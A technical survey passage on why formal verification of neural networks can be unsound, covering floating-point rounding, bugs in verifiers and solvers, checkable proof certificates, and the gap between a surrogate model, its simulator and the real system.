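Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic was not in doubt. The network, as run, still classified some certified inputs differently from other inputs within the certified distance. The certifier usually overestimates L, but this did not leave enough room for rounding in the network.

| Number format | Largest relative rounding error | Distances at which certificates failed | Effect of the corrected check |
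|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | no loss |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 27 percentage points fewer inputs certified |
| 16-bit | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ | no inputs certified |

The distances for 32-bit networks are far too small to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no failures for normally trained networks. But this result depends on the rounding errors being small, and a certifier that assumes real arithmetic does not check their size.

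Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not fix the problem. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so a network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts the rounding separately:

margin at x − L·r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within r of x. The proof uses E₁ to bound the exact margin at x from the computed one, then the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin at any other input within r of x, and finally E₂ to bound the computed margin at that input. A further condition at each layer ensures that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

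The rounding bounds are calculated one layer at a time. An error of D entering a layer becomes at most αD + β. Here α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, and β accounts for the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The correction is simpler for a surrogate, because one can add the output's total rounding error to the certified bound.

The effect of the correction varied widely. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of certified test images fell from 95.7% to 95.5% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Another network with the same design as the CIFAR-10 one lost only 1.2 points. Murray attributes the difference mainly to how large the inputs are relative to the certified change. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well, and measuring how far the two results differ, raised the CIFAR-10 share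 to 33.0%.

The method fails at 16 bits because the bound on rounding error becomes too large. When a computer adds up 1,000 products, the standard bound is 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic and 63% in 16-bit arithmetic. The actual error is usually much smaller, so a 16-bit network may be accurate even though the method can't prove it.

### Matching the proof to the machine

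Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding its output as deployed. A verifier can handle its own rounding carefully and still bound only the exact output. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks designed to depend on details of the arithmetic. All eight reported proofs that were false when the network ran at a different precision from the one the verifier assumed.

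Interval arithmetic can close this gap, but the verifier must add the numbers in the same order as the deployed program, at the same precision and with the same rounding rule, while rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Szász and colleagues proved that the resulting interval contains the deployed network's output if the order of operations is fixed and known. If the order can vary, an interval computed in one order may not contain the result of another. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the largest result is NP-hard.

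A bound can be safe without relying on that order. The standard estimate for sums, which Murray uses, holds for every order because it depends only on the absolute values of the terms. This makes it looser, and Murray's computer-checked version of the proof covers only one fixed order. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) describes two new verifiers designed to handle any order, with a publication in preparation. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors are easier to bound.

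The same problem affects counterexamples. In the 2025 verification competition, some counterexamples violated a claim on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions used for checking and required every submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If a counterexample's output misses the threshold by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against others that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

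How much rounding error matters depends on the tolerance. *LeanBET* (2026) describes a program that calculates surface areas from adsorption measurements. The program runs in floating point, but its correctness proof uses real numbers. The paper justifies this by noting that experimental noise is far larger than rounding error. Rounding error is probably also far smaller than the tolerance for most surrogates that run in 32-bit arithmetic with tolerances around 0.01. This is less clear for 16-bit networks, or for networks that subtract large numbers to get a small one.

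### Bugs in the verifier

Error from a bug in the verifier is harder to bound than rounding error, because a false proof can be wrong by any amount. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Three of the four verifiers they tested (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported proofs of claims that planted counterexamples showed to be false.

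The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use. For layers that average neighbouring values, its code was correct only if the averaging window moved by its own width, and otherwise it gave wrong bounds without warning. For one network, both verifiers "proved" all nine claims that had planted counterexamples. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, although its developers suspected the connection to an external solver.

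None of the verifiers produced a false proof for the benchmark's fully connected ReLU networks, the most common type of surrogate. This offers limited reassurance because only four of the 26 networks were of this type.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that three of the seven verifiers gave 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the total rose to 495 across five verifiers, with 437 from one of them. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

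General-purpose solvers have similar problems. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects in five solvers, including z3, a widely used SMT solver. z3 sometimes returned "unsatisfiable" when a solution existed, and "unsatisfiable" is the result that certifies a surrogate's error bound.

### Certificates that a small program can check

A user can easily check a counterexample, but has nothing to inspect when a verifier reports that none exists. Proving the whole verifier correct is unrealistic because mature verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls such direct verification "close to infeasible".

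The verifier can instead write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program then checks. For linear constraints, a certificate can be a list of non-negative multipliers. Take the right half of the running example, with x in [0.5, 1] and a tolerance of 0.07. Let y be the output of the second unit, so that N(x) = 0.5x + y. As before, the tangent at 0.75 shows that x² is at least 1.5x − 0.5625. If N exceeded x² by 0.07 or more, two inequalities would have to hold:

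y − x + 0.4925 ≥ 0,

x − y − 0.5 ≥ 0.

The first inequality is the condition for a counterexample, with the line in place of x². The second holds because the unit is active on this box. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives −0.0075 ≥ 0, which is false, so no x satisfies both. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 1. A checker only has to add fractions, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

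*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops this approach with exact fractions, so users don't need to trust the solver or its rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one such certificate takes time proportional to its size. But a full proof needs a certificate for every case into which the verifier splits the problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of cases in a Marabou proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens these proofs by removing intermediate results that the conclusion doesn't use.

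A surrogate's certificate also has to cover the true function f. In Mathiesen and colleagues' method, Marabou handles only the network, so a complete checker would also have to confirm that each Taylor enclosure contains f and that the boxes leave no gaps. In the example, this means checking the inequality for x² and checking that the two halves cover [0, 1].

The checker can have bugs too. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including the well-known drat-trim, and argues for accepting only answers that a formally verified checker has confirmed. For neural networks, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs that is written in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls it the first certified proof checker in the field. Certificates are not yet standard,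 and the organisers of the 2025 competition describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem or network. One solver that Philipp examined produced valid proofs that refuted a different problem from the one it was given. Neural networks are prone to this kind of mismatch because they usually pass through several file formats between training and verification. An exported network may omit branches that the program didn't use during export, or treat the edges of an image differently, so the proof covers a different network from the one in use.

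*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network once in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, and uses that definition for execution, differentiation and bound checking. Lean also checks certificates from external verifiers against it. The system includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic, and George and colleagues have tried it on examples including PINNs and controllers. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors, so users still have to trust that this code matches the definition.

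Murray's work has a similar limit. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier used in the experiments is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Machine-checked proofs about networks were practical by 2026, but these systems still relied on some unverified code between the theorem and the running program.

### From the reference model to the real system

Even a perfect proof relates the surrogate only to the function f as somebody wrote it down. If f is a simulator and R(x) is what really happens, the triangle inequality gives

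|R(x) − N(x)| ≤ |R(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − N(x)|.

The certified bound limits only the surrogate's error relative to the simulator. If the simulator is within 0.05 of reality and the surrogate is within 0.001 of the simulator, the total error can be up to 0.051. Making the surrogate ten times more accurate reduces this only to 0.0501, so certifying the tighter tolerance would achieve little. Even a surrogate that matched the simulator exactly could be off by up to 0.05, because it would reproduce the simulator's errors.

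Proofs can bound some parts of the simulator's error. A solver that divides space into a grid introduces a discretisation error, which theorems bound for many equations. If a physical constant is known only to lie within a range, the surrogate can take it as an additional input and be certified for the whole range. But only measurements can show how much error comes from what an equation leaves out, such as a chemical reaction that its author didn't know about.

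Comparing the simulator with measurements brings back the problem of finite samples, because the simulator could be badly wrong under conditions nobody has measured. If the measured conditions are chosen at random, the 59-run rule for random tests also applies to these comparisons. Measurement noise can make them less precise, and the result may no longer hold after the equipment has aged.

A certified bound also doesn't cover error in the input. It compares f and N at the same x, but in operation the surrogate may receive a sensor reading that differs from the real state by up to δ. If K_f is a Lipschitz constant of the true function, the total error is then at most ε + K_f·δ, provided the reading is also in the domain. With K_f = 2 and a sensor accurate to 0.01, sensor error can add as much as 0.02, twice the tolerance of 0.01 used above.

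In control, the disturbance can include the simulator's error. Mathiesen and colleagues note that the linear functions that enclose f can also enclose a bounded disturbance in the system itself. If the real system differs from f by up to 0.05 and f differs from the surrogate by up to 0.01, the disturbance d can be as large as 0.06. For the unstable system with L = 2, this raises the Grönwall bound at t = 3 from 2.0 to 12. With the stabilising controller and an accurate sensor, the state still settles to within 0.03 of zero.
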